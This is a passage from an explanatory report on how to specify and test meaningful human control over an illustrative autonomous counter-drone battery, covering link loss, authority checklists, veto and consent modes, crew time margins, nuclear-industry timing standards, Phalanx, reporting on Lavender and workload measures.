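A launcher under veto should fire only while its link to the crew is working. The console could send a signal every second, and the launcher could hold fire if none arrives for 2 seconds (both figures are illustrative). Any approval already sent should also expire when the link is lost, so that the launcher does not act on it when the link returns. Designers must also decide what an interceptor already in the air does if it loses contact. Boulanin and colleagues note that some existing weapons cancel their mission or self-destruct when they leave the conditions they were programmed for.

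If a battery holds fire whenever it loses its link, an attacker can stop it from firing by jamming the link. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) warns that an automatic stop can itself do harm, as when a self-driving car halts on a busy motorway. A second link by cable would reduce the jamming problem, as would a switch at the launcher if the person there has enough information to use it. The case for firing without a link is strongest when only hostile drones could be in the area, which the commander should have to establish beforehand.

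At a change of watch, the crew must hand over authority as well as the picture on the screen. The outgoing crew should tell the incoming one which mode the launcher is in, which stops are in force, which tracks are awaiting a decision and what area and hours the orders cover. The launcher should return to consent mode during the handover, and the incoming commander should have to personally reselect veto mode. Approvals for individual shots should lapse, since the new commander has not seen the evidence for them. If an attack starts during the handover, the outgoing crew keeps control until the attack is over.

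### A checklist for each decision

The ICRC sets out three conditions for effective supervision of an autonomous system. The operator needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a permanent communication link or a physical control. The accidents suggest adding authority to this list, because a person with a clear view and a working button may still be forbidden to press it. For each decision, the specifier can then check that one named person has:

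- the information to decide;
- the time to decide and act;
- the authority to do so without asking anyone else;
- a working means to act.

The same person must have all four at the same time. "Named" means the watch roster shows who holds the role and who takes over if that person leaves the console. Assigning the role to "the battery" or "the operators" is not enough, because each crew member may assume that another is handling it.

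The checklist will reveal a decision that nobody is in a position to make, but meeting the conditions does not guarantee good decisions. The ICRC warns that people supervising a machine can trust it too much, shift moral responsibility onto it (the "moral buffer"), intervene too late, or make things worse by taking over abruptly. For example, a pilot who switches off the autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing may lose control of it.

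Here is a first draft for the illustrative battery, operating under veto.

| Decision | Who makes it | Information | Time | Authority | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set targets, area and hours | Battery commander | Threat reports and flight plans | Before the watch | Yes, within the base's orders | Settings page |
| Choose consent or veto | Battery commander | Air picture, link status, crew present | Before or early in an attack | Yes | Mode switch |
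| Correct a label | Tracking operator | Camera, altitude, speed, identification reply | Seconds | Yes | Relabel control |
| Let a proposed shot go ahead | Battery commander | Label and the evidence for it | 15 seconds | Yes | Veto control |
| Stop a shot at a misidentified track | Tracking operator | Camera shows a light aircraft | Less than 15 seconds | **No, only the commander may order a stop** | **None at this console** |
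| Abort an interceptor in flight | Fire-control operator | Track and interceptor position | Seconds | Yes, on a fixed list of grounds | Abort control |
| Resume fire after a stop | Battery commander | Reason for the stop | As long as the threat allows | Yes | Release control |

The fifth row fails. Suppose the launcher will fire 15 seconds after it proposes a shot. The tracking operator, who cannot veto the shot, recognises a light aircraft on the camera after 5 seconds and calls out. The commander is talking to the base by radio and takes another 12 seconds to understand and press the veto control, 2 seconds after the interceptor has launched. Correcting the label does not help, because in this draft the launcher keeps a proposal active after the label changes.

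Anyone in the crew should be able to stop a shot, using a control at every console, but only the commander should be able to release the track again. Stopping should be this easy because the commander can undo a mistaken stop in a few seconds, while a hit is permanent. A faster way to reach the commander would also help a little, but it is less dependable. The launcher should also cancel its proposal whenever the tracking operator corrects a label.

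Under this arrangement, a nervous operator could hold fire on a real drone when only seconds remain to engage it, so an individual stop should apply to one track and leave the rest of the battery working. Junior people may also hesitate to overrule a commander. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy found that "forceful backup" had been lacking, which suggests that people need to practice using the authority they have in writing.

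### How much control is enough

The checklist can show that a person is able to make a decision, but governments and their critics disagree about which decisions a person must make. US policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording has the advantage of covering both a vehicle that cannot wait for approval to defend itself against a rocket and a team that may have days to plan a strike on a building. But such a broad standard is difficult for a design to fail. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, described the standard as far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

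Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, also reject a single formula, but they want written rules instead of flexibility. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which opposes autonomous weapons. By default, a human would select the target or choose among targets suggested by a program. States could agree on exceptions based on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. A human veto might be acceptable for defending occupied sites or vehicles, and their examples are the American Phalanx, Israeli Iron Dome and German MANTIS. Weapons with features that make their behaviour less predictable, including learned decision-making, would need closer human control.

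These rules conflict for the illustrative battery. It defends an occupied base, which favours allowing veto, but it relies on a learned classifier, which counts against allowing it. A specifier could test the classifier thoroughly in the local traffic, which would reduce the uncertainty about its errors but not remove it.

In a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues argue that human supervision alone is insufficient. A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. They would therefore combine supervision with limits on what the weapon may target and where and when it may operate, and with control of its surroundings, for example by keeping civilian aircraft away.

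Landmines show why the combination matters. A mine can reliably explode whenever enough weight presses on it, but whoever laid it cannot know who will step there. Armies tried to control the surroundings with fences and warning signs. These failed to protect civilians adequately, and most states banned anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa Treaty. A battery left in veto mode all night has some of the same unpredictability because any object that resembles a drone could trigger it.

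The Dutch government has favoured counting commanders' planning decisions as human control over the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this too permissive when the weapon will look for targets nobody knew about in advance. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, similarly argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that the law requires judgements about each attack in its particular circumstances, so earlier human input cannot substitute for control at the point of use. She adds that designers may have to make systems run at human speed.

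### The argument from speed

The strongest objection to that view is that an enemy will not allow it. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine contains a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the chapter, faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also forecasts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

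The same document warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". The document leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever tools they use. The chapter therefore describes a possible future and does not by itself authorise removing the operator from a weapon in service.

Speed is a good reason for some autonomy. If a missile will arrive before a person can read the screen, requiring consent for each shot leaves no defence. Armed forces have accepted such autonomy for decades, but within narrow limits. In a 2017 survey cited by the ICRC, SIPRI found 49 weapon systems that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Almost all had a human supervisor, and they generally attacked objects such as missiles and rockets in places with few civilians. This record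 supports autonomy where the threat leaves no time and the target is easy to recognise, but gives much less support to "completely autonomous systems" that would search a wider area for more ambiguous targets.

The argument also confuses the speed of the attack with the speed of the response. The enemy controls how fast a drone approaches, but the designers decide how long the battery takes to declare it, how many steps approval needs and whether the commander has to search for the altitude. Removing avoidable delays may leave enough time for a person to consent, and whoever writes the specification should try that before removing the person from the decision.

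A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Which weapons this statement covers depends on what counts as AI. A gun like Phalanx can engage incoming missiles unless an operator vetoes the engagement, but the ICRC says weapons of this kind generally use simple rule-based software, so an official could exclude them. That reason would not apply to the illustrative battery if it fired on a learned classifier's label without approval, and doing so would contradict the official's statement.

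The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 and also requires a review every year. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update. He asked how the department would mitigate the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The meaning of "appropriate levels" may change during the life of the battery, so a specifier would do better to write the mode rules into the requirements than to rely on that phrase.

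### A rule for the battery

Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest writing rules in an "if-then" form, and the limits proposed by Boulanin and colleagues supply most of the conditions. For the illustrative battery, the result might read:

> *The launcher shall hold fire until the battery commander approves each shot. The commander may select control by veto for up to 15 minutes if the tracking operator has confirmed at least five hostile drones, air traffic control reports no crewed aircraft within 15 km, the identification equipment is working, all three crew members are at their consoles and the launcher link is working. If any condition ceases to hold, the launcher shall return to control by consent.*

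The figures are illustrative. Requiring a person to confirm the drones prevents the classifier's own errors from justifying the looser mode. The time limit forces the commander to reconsider, and the condition on crewed aircraft addresses the mistake that would probably kill the most people.

Supporters of faster systems would have some reason to object to the rule's last sentence. If a light aircraft strays within 15 km during a mass attack, the battery returns to consent when the crew is busiest, and the commander must approve at least five shots one at a time. Whether that is feasible depends on how long each approval takes and how far away the nearest drone is.

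## Checking that people have time to act

A crew can approve or stop a shot only if the *time available* is longer than the *time required*. The time available runs from the cue, such as a new hostile track on the screen, to the last moment when the crew's action would still work. The time required is how long the crew takes to respond to the cue. The *time margin* is the time available minus the time required, and if it is negative, the crew acts too late.

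In the illustrative battery, a drone takes 100 seconds to fly from the point where the system declares it to the line 1 km from the base. The launcher needs 5 seconds to carry out an order to fire, and the interceptor needs another 5 to reach the drone. The crew therefore has 100 − 5 − 5 = 90 seconds to act.

### Dividing the response into steps

In those 90 seconds, the crew has to notice the track, understand what it is, consult anyone who may know more, decide and act. Evaluators cannot see a person understand something, so they need a visible event to mark the end of each step. The medians below are illustrative. Half of all responses take longer than the median.

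| Step | Ends when | Recorded by | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The tracking operator looks at the track | Eye tracker | 5 s |
| Understanding | The tracking operator says what the object is | Intercom | 25 s |
| Consulting | Air traffic control answers the commander | Radio | 20 s |
| Deciding | The commander gives the order | Intercom | 10 s |
| Acting | The fire-control operator presses the launch control | Console log | 3 s |

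The medians add up to 63 seconds. In a real trial, the sum might not equal the median of the whole response, because steps can overlap and a crew that is slow at one may be quick at another. Evaluators should also time the whole response from cue to launch order, and use the individual step times to see which steps take longest.

If the console does not exist yet, designers can estimate the times with a task model. They list the steps, give each a range of durations and simulate the sequence many times. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Safety-related operator actions* describes such a model for nuclear plants. The model predicts a spread of times for completing an action correctly. Its accuracy depends on the list of steps. For example, if designers forget that air traffic control sometimes fails to answer the radio, the model will underestimate how long the battery's crew will take.

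Human reliability analysis turns these times into a probability of failure. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* explains a method called HCR/ORE, whose inputs include the total time window, the delay before the cue, the crew's median response time and the time needed to work the controls. The analyst also needs to know how much response times vary.

### Why the median misleads

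The battery's median margin is 90 − 63 = 27 seconds. But if 5% of responses take longer than 101 seconds, the margin at the 95th percentile is 90 − 101 = −11 seconds.

To estimate how many responses come too late, assume that they follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. It suits response times because a crew can be only a little faster than usual but can be very much slower, for example if nobody answers the radio. The calculation has two steps:

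- The spread of the logarithms is σ = ln(101 ÷ 63) ÷ 1.645 = 0.287, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile.
- The 90-second limit lies ln(90 ÷ 63) ÷ 0.287 = 1.24 standard deviations above the middle. About 11% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

Roughly one response in nine would therefore come too late, even though the typical response has almost half a minute to spare.

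The time available also depends on the drone's speed. A drone flying at 60 metres per second instead of 50 would reach the 1 km line in 83 seconds, leaving the crew 73 seconds to act, and about 30% of responses would be late. Specifiers should calculate the margin for the fastest drone they expect as well as for the usual one.

Estimating the 95th percentile of response time takes many trials. In 20 independent runs, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that every response is faster than the true 95th percentile, so using the slowest run as the estimate could easily make the crew look quicker than it is. With 59 runs, the chance falls to 5%. If the crew never responds in a run, evaluators should count that run as late. Leaving it out because it has no response time would remove the worst failures from the data.

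In the draft arrangement for control by veto, stopping a shot has its own deadline, because the launcher fires 15 seconds after proposing it. If the proposal appears at the same moment as the track, a crew that needs 5 seconds to notice, 25 to understand and 3 to press the control has a median margin of 15 − 33 = −18 seconds. Putting a stop control at every console, as suggested in the checklist of authority, would not help a crew that has not yet worked out what it is seeing.

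### The nuclear industry's method

Nuclear engineers have been asking for decades whether operators have time to act. The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984) set time tests that a safety action had to pass before designers could leave it to an operator. If an action failed, designers had to automate it or redesign the system.

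The 1994 edition used minimum times. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, explain how it divided an event at the alarm, the end of diagnosis, the step in the procedure that calls for action, and the start and finish of that action. It then set times for diagnosis and action according to how often the event was likely to happen:

| Type of event | Diagnosis | Action, with *n* manipulations | Total for one manipulation |
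|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | 5 min | 1 + *n* min | 7 min |
| Infrequent | 10 min | 3 + *n* min | 14 min |
| Limiting fault (the rarest type) | 20 min | 5 + *n* min | 26 min |

These times were based on the 95% level of operators' responses in simulators, so they avoided the problem with medians. Rarer events received more time, presumably because crews have less practice with them. A mass drone attack would also be rare for most batteries, so a trial with routine single drones could underestimate how long the crew would need.

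How designers classify an event can greatly change the minimum time they must allow for people to act. Lee and colleagues, who worked for a Korean engineering company, looked at a break in a pipe that carries water out of a reactor's cooling system. Korean plants assumed that operators would take 30 minutes to act. The regulator accepted 10 minutes for the American design on which those plants were based. Under the 1994 standard, the minimum would be 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how often the designers expected the pipe to break. Whoever specifies a weapon should therefore record the assumptions behind a time limit so that a reviewer can challenge them.

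The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document time limits. Tracking matters for a battery because a software update or a new radio procedure could slow the crew by several seconds after it has passed its trials.

The times in the 1994 standard don't suit air defence, because even the shortest total is more than four times as long as the drone's whole approach. The rule about automation also needs care. In a nuclear plant, the automatic action is usually protective, such as starting emergency cooling. A battery protects the base by firing, but firing could kill the people in a misidentified aircraft. A shortage of time is therefore a weaker argument for automating a shot than for automating a cooling pump, though it is a strong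 argument for automating a hold on fire when the evidence changes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) is easier to adapt. It concerns actions that operators take around a plant during a fire and distinguishes *feasible* actions from *reliable* ones. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that an action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate.

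The commission assembled a panel of six experts to decide how much extra time a real fire would require. In one example, operators took 24 minutes to switch a cooling system to its backup during a demonstration. The panellists estimated that the same work would take between 28 and 46 minutes in a real fire. They eventually agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time.

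The illustrative battery fails that test, because twice its median response time of 63 seconds is 126 seconds and the crew has only 90. The factor of two was a judgement about fires, not a measurement of air-defence crews, but it is sensible here because, with the battery's spread of response times, fewer than 1% of responses would take more than twice the median. If the 95th percentile were 130 seconds instead of 101, about 6% would, so the spread still has to be measured.

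The panel also warned evaluators not to choose their most recently trained crew and let it prepare. Evaluators should start people as far from the action as is reasonable and give them other work that competes for their attention. For the battery, a trial could begin with the commander on the radio and the tracking operator looking at another part of the sky.

### Measured response times

The largest body of evidence on how quickly people take over from automation comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a driver sat in a simulator with hands off the wheel until an alert sounded or a hazard appeared. The researchers then measured how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button.

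The studies reported 520 average times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with an overall mean of 2.72. Where experiments compared two conditions directly, several differences were large:

| Condition | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound added to a visual-only alert | −1.41 s |

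The last figure comes from only a few studies. The effect of practice matters especially in trials of a battery, because the average of ten runs by the same crew will probably be faster than the average of ten crews each facing their first attack.

The drivers also took longer to respond when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues think that people with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or settle into a better position. The longest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A crew that responds slowly in a relaxed trial may therefore be able to respond faster, but a fast response under pressure may be a poor one. Some of the studies found that drivers who had little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

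The 2.72 seconds should not go into a battery's specification. Taking the wheel is a familiar action that one person can start before fully understanding the situation. The battery's crew has to decide whether a label is right, and three people have to talk to each other and to air traffic control. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and the averages left out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues caution against using their results to set a safe time limit.

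Their finding about variation may be more transferable. Studies with longer average times also had more variation in those times, with a correlation of 0.82. If a new display slows the battery's median response in a trial, evaluators should expect the slowest responses to get slower too, perhaps by more seconds than the median does.

Comparable public data on air-defence crews are hard to find. Accident reports give individual times, such as the minute or so that the Patriot crew had before it fired on the Tornado, but these come from cases that went wrong and are little guide to how crews usually perform. The battery's buyer will have to measure its own crews' performance. Crews will be slower when tired and will have less time for each drone when several arrive together.

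### What to do about a negative margin

The specifier can change either term in the subtraction. The table shows the effect on the illustrative battery, assuming the spread stays proportional to the median.

| Change | Time available to the crew | Median response | Late responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 s | 63 s | 11% |
| Declare drones at 7 km instead of 6 km | 110 s | 63 s | 3% |
| Halve the time for consulting | 90 s | 53 s | 3% |
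| Authorise in advance, with no consulting or separate decision by the commander | 90 s | 33 s | Well under 1% |

*Detecting earlier* gives the crew 20 more seconds for each extra kilometre, but may require a better radar or one placed further out. The calculated benefit is probably too high, because an object looks smaller on camera at 7 km and the tracking operator may need longer to identify it. Crews may also use some of the extra time to be more thorough, as the drivers did, which is good provided they still finish before the deadline.

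*Removing a step* is cheaper but can remove a safeguard. The commander calls air traffic control to find out whether a light aircraft is in the area. A crew that skips the call will fire sooner, but is more likely to shoot at a light aircraft by mistake. It would be better to show current flight information beside the track, so the commander gets the same answer without a radio call. The call would remain as a backup for aircraft that do not appear in the flight data.

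*Authorising in advance* lets the operators engage without asking the commander each time. The commander sets limits beforehand, such as allowing them to engage only objects below a certain height, approaching from one direction, during the next 15 minutes. This saves the most time, but the commander decides before seeing any tracks. It therefore suits places where the limits themselves exclude most protected objects, such as airspace that air traffic control has closed.

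*Holding fire by default* means that about 11 of every 100 drones pass the battery's line because the response comes too late, and the base relies on shelters, jamming or a second weapon closer in. This may be the right choice if a wrong shot could bring down a crewed aircraft and a missed drone would damage a runway. If a missed drone could kill dozens of people in a barracks, the base would need a dependable second layer of defence.

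If none of these changes produces an acceptable margin, the remaining choice is not to field the battery in that place or against that threat. Project teams may resist this after spending years on a system, so before trials begin, the specification should state the largest acceptable share of late responses.

### Phalanx

Some threats arrive too quickly for better crew procedures to help. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US warships carry as a last defence against missiles. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes such weapons as built for automated responses that "exceed human reaction times". In automatic mode, Phalanx finds, assesses and engages a threat by itself, while in manual mode it recommends firing and an operator fires the gun.

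In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* cites a CNN report that the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. The Navy had not confirmed which weapon it used when Military Times published its story, but RTX, which makes the gun, also credits Phalanx in *Last line of defense*. At an illustrative 300 metres per second, a missile covers a nautical mile in about 6 seconds, and the battery's crew would take 5 of those seconds to notice it.

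A person therefore has to make the decision earlier, when switching the gun to automatic. That choice is easier to defend for Phalanx than it would be for most weapons because, like most autonomous defences already in service, it is used against easily recognised targets in places with few civilians. The ICRC also notes that crews mostly activate autonomous modes for limited periods.

The illustrative battery needs such a mode much less. The drones it faces take 100 seconds to arrive, and they fly at about the speed of a slow light aircraft, so speed does little to distinguish them from one. A supplier who cites Phalanx as a precedent for automatic fire should have to show that the battery has similarly little time and that its targets are as easy to recognise.

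RTX says that the Block 1B version of Phalanx has control stations where operators can identify a target visually before engaging it. These are useful against slower targets such as helicopters and boats, which the crew may have time to look at. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Navy Times that it was "obviously not an optimal situation" if the gun had to stop the missile. Ships also carry longer-range defences, which give the crew more time and more chances to hit.

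### Short reviews of AI-nominated targets

People who review a list of targets often don't have to act before a missile arrives, yet they may spend less time on each target than the battery's crew does. The best-known allegation of such quick review concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), it scored people from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched characteristics associated with militants.

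In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers often approved Lavender's suggestions with little checking. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) reproduces the key passage, in which one source described the human role as a "rubber stamp". He said that he or his colleagues normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male.

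The Israeli military disputes this account. It said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions, as quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports that the military describes such systems as tools for managing intelligence.

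The evidence for the 20-second figure is limited. Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, and only one of them gave that figure, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Guardian got the same six officers' accounts from Abraham, so its coverage is not independent confirmation. Fortune said it could not verify the accounts. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a later +972 Magazine article, attributes the figure to "intelligence officers" in the plural, which makes it sound more widely reported than it was. However, the military's statement does not rule out the figure, because it describes what analysts are required to do, and they could still spend only 20 seconds on a target.

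If the account is accurate, the reviews would have caught few mistakes. According to the sources cited by Fortune, officers knew Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and its list once contained as many as 37,000 people. If that accuracy applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have removed some women but left the misidentified men. These figures do not show how many of those people the military attacked.

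The length of the list also helps explain why reviews might be so short. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, while an illustrative 30 minutes on each would take 18,500 hours. RUSI suggests that pressure to approve large numbers of targets probably combined with fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. Commanders can make time for longer reviews by adding analysts or accepting fewer nominations.

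For a targeting aid, the specifier can therefore work backwards from the time a proper review takes. If trials show that analysts need 30 minutes to check the underlying intelligence, ten analysts working eight hours each can review 10 × 8 × 2 = 160 targets a day. The software should hold further nominations until someone is free to examine them, and it should record which evidence the analyst opened and for how long. A record of 20-second approvals with the intelligence unopened would show that nobody had checked it. A long review would not prove that the analyst thought carefully, since the file may just have been open on the screen.

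## Measuring workload and setting limits on it

The battery's median response of 63 seconds applies when the crew has only one drone to deal with. If a second drone appears before the crew has finished with the first, either the second has to wait or the crew rushes both. Response times may not show the early stages of overload, because people often keep up their speed by working harder or by skipping checks that nobody is timing. Evaluators therefore need to measure workload as well.

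### Asking the operators

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task to rate its workload. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes it as the de facto method, used in hospitals, control rooms and cockpits. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* drew on ratings of ten workload factors from 16 experiments, ranging from simple control tasks to aircraft simulations.

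The operator rates six aspects of the task from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from success to failure, so a high rating always means a heavier load. The operator then looks at all 15 possible pairs of aspects and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an aspect wins is its weight. NASA combines the ratings and weights in a weighted average. Here is an illustrative result for the battery's tracking operator after a simulated mass attack:

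| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,080 |

The weighted score is 1,080 ÷ 15 = 72. Some evaluators skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here is 340 ÷ 6 = 57. The two methods give different scores for the same person doing the same work, so a trial has to use one method throughout.

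Nobody can tell whether a NASA-TLX workload score of 72 is too high without knowing how well the operator performed. People use the scales differently, and an operator who rates a task at 72 may make fewer mistakes than a colleague who rates it at 50. The score is more useful for comparisons, such as between the same operators' workload on two versions of a display. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, found that the 1986 paper introducing the scale tested its validity but did not measure its reliability, meaning how consistent the scores are.

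The Bedford scale, which British researchers developed with test pilots, is quicker. The operator answers up to three questions. If the operator could not complete the task, the rating is 10. If the workload was intolerable, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. If the workload was tolerable but should be reduced, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. Otherwise it is 1, 2 or 3. The operator picks the exact number within that range by judging how much capacity was left for other tasks.

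A rating of 6 or lower means the operator found the workload tolerable, but it is a weak criterion for a pass because an operator who has overlooked a track may still feel comfortable. The single number also does not show whether the radio, the display or the number of tracks caused the workload.

An operator can complete the NASA-TLX between runs of a live trial and call out a Bedford rating during a lull, but it is harder to ask for ratings in the middle of an attack. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, asked people commanding robots in a field exercise to rate their workload about every ten minutes. In one difficult shift, only one scheduled rating coincided with a high reading from the workload sensors, and the researchers failed to collect it because of distraction.

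### Measuring without a questionnaire

A *secondary task* is a small extra job that shows how much capacity the main job leaves free. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) had people supervise four simulated drones while answering questions from a simulated superior officer in a chat window. In a trial of the battery, someone at the base could radio the operator to ask how many tracks are on the screen. An operator who usually answers in 4 seconds but takes 15 during an attack probably has little attention to spare.

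The extra task should be something the crew would do anyway. Pressing a button whenever a light comes on would give cleaner data, but it would add a distraction that doesn't belong in a live firing. Evaluators also have to watch the main task, because an operator who neglects a drone to answer the radio will seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

Researchers can estimate workload from *physiological signals* without asking operators any questions. Adams and colleagues fitted their commanders with a microphone and a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and used a meter to record the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, hearing and speaking workload, which the researchers combined into an overall figure every five seconds. They classed 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

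The equipment worked poorly outside the laboratory. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones. No eye tracker would fit with the virtual-reality headset, so they took visual workload from a computer model of someone supervising a single large drone. Heart rate rises with stress as well as physical effort, and at one point the sensors showed a commander in physical overload although, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, that person was not active enough for this to be real. The overall workload estimate at that moment was 61, while the commander's own ratings came to 39 on a similar scale. The two figures measure slightly different things, and there was no third measurement to show which was closer to the commander's actual workload.

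Because these sensors are so unreliable, a specifier should not use heart rate to pass or fail a crew. The readings can still help evaluators find moments in a recording to examine more closely, provided the straps and microphones do not hinder the crew.

*Utilisation*, the share of working time an operator spends on tasks, is often the easiest measure to collect in a live trial. Evaluators can work it out afterwards from console logs, intercom recordings and video. But an operator who is reading the screen may leave no trace in the log, and one who has failed to notice a problem also looks idle.

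### Too little to do

Overload makes a crew late or careless, and a crew with too little to do can be slow to notice the one event that matters. If the illustrative battery gets one track an hour and each track occupies the tracking operator for 43 seconds, utilisation is 43 ÷ 3,600 = 1.2%, which is an easy watch by that measure.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem in the 1940s because wartime radar operators were missing signals. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in equal steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the two-hour session went on, and much of the decline in detection came within the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews later argued that such monitoring is stressful and takes hard mental work, so an operator could give a quiet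 watch a high NASA-TLX score.

Mackworth's volunteers had no alarm, whereas the battery's alert would help the operator with any drone labelled as hostile. The operator would still have to notice a drone that the classifier has mislabelled as a bird. Evaluators can test this by flying such a drone late in an uneventful watch and timing how long the operator takes to report it. If operators do much worse after an hour than after ten minutes, the crew should rotate the job more often. This decline can occur in well-rested people, and sleep loss makes it worse.

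The sensors might not detect underload. Adams and colleagues recorded no instance of it in the robot exercise, but twice a commander had nothing to do while waiting for a colleague. The overall workload estimates at those times were 36 and 35, within the normal range. One likely reason is that the researchers had replaced missing visual and speech readings with average values, which would keep the overall estimates from falling very low.

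### How many tracks one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use a formula called *fan-out* to estimate how many vehicles one person can control. The formula uses interaction time, which is how long the person must attend to a vehicle to get it working acceptably, and neglect time, which is how long the vehicle can then be left alone.

> Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The same reasoning applies to tracks that the battery's operator has to keep rechecking. Suppose each check takes 10 seconds and the operator can then safely leave the track unchecked for 50 seconds. Fan-out is 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6 tracks, because the operator can check five others before returning to the first.

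This assumes that the operator turns to each track at exactly the right moment. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time, which includes time spent in a queue and time before the operator realises that anything needs attention:

> Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each track waits 15 seconds on average, the battery's figure falls to 50 ÷ (10 + 15) + 1 = 3 tracks. This is still an upper limit, not a recommended load.

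To measure waiting, Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, most of them cadets or serving officers, none of whom had operational experience with drones. Each worked with one of four levels of automation and completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required new plans and one with 13. Waiting in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waiting because the operator had not realised that a drone needed help averaged 264 seconds. In the busier session, including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation.

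The 36% reduction came from the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Control by veto gave operators less to do but did not keep them aware of what needed doing. The percentages are rough because only three people were tested at each level of automation. Even so, the result gives anyone specifying a system good reason to reject a supplier's estimate that leaves out waiting time.

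### The 70% limit

Cummings and Mitchell also state that people perform significantly worse when their utilisation exceeds 70%. Suppose the battery's tracking operator is busy for all of the 63-second response except the 20 seconds when the commander consults air traffic control, which leaves 43 seconds of work per track. One track every 90 seconds then gives a utilisation of 43 ÷ 90 = 48%, and one every 60 seconds gives 43 ÷ 60 = 72%, just over the 70% limit.

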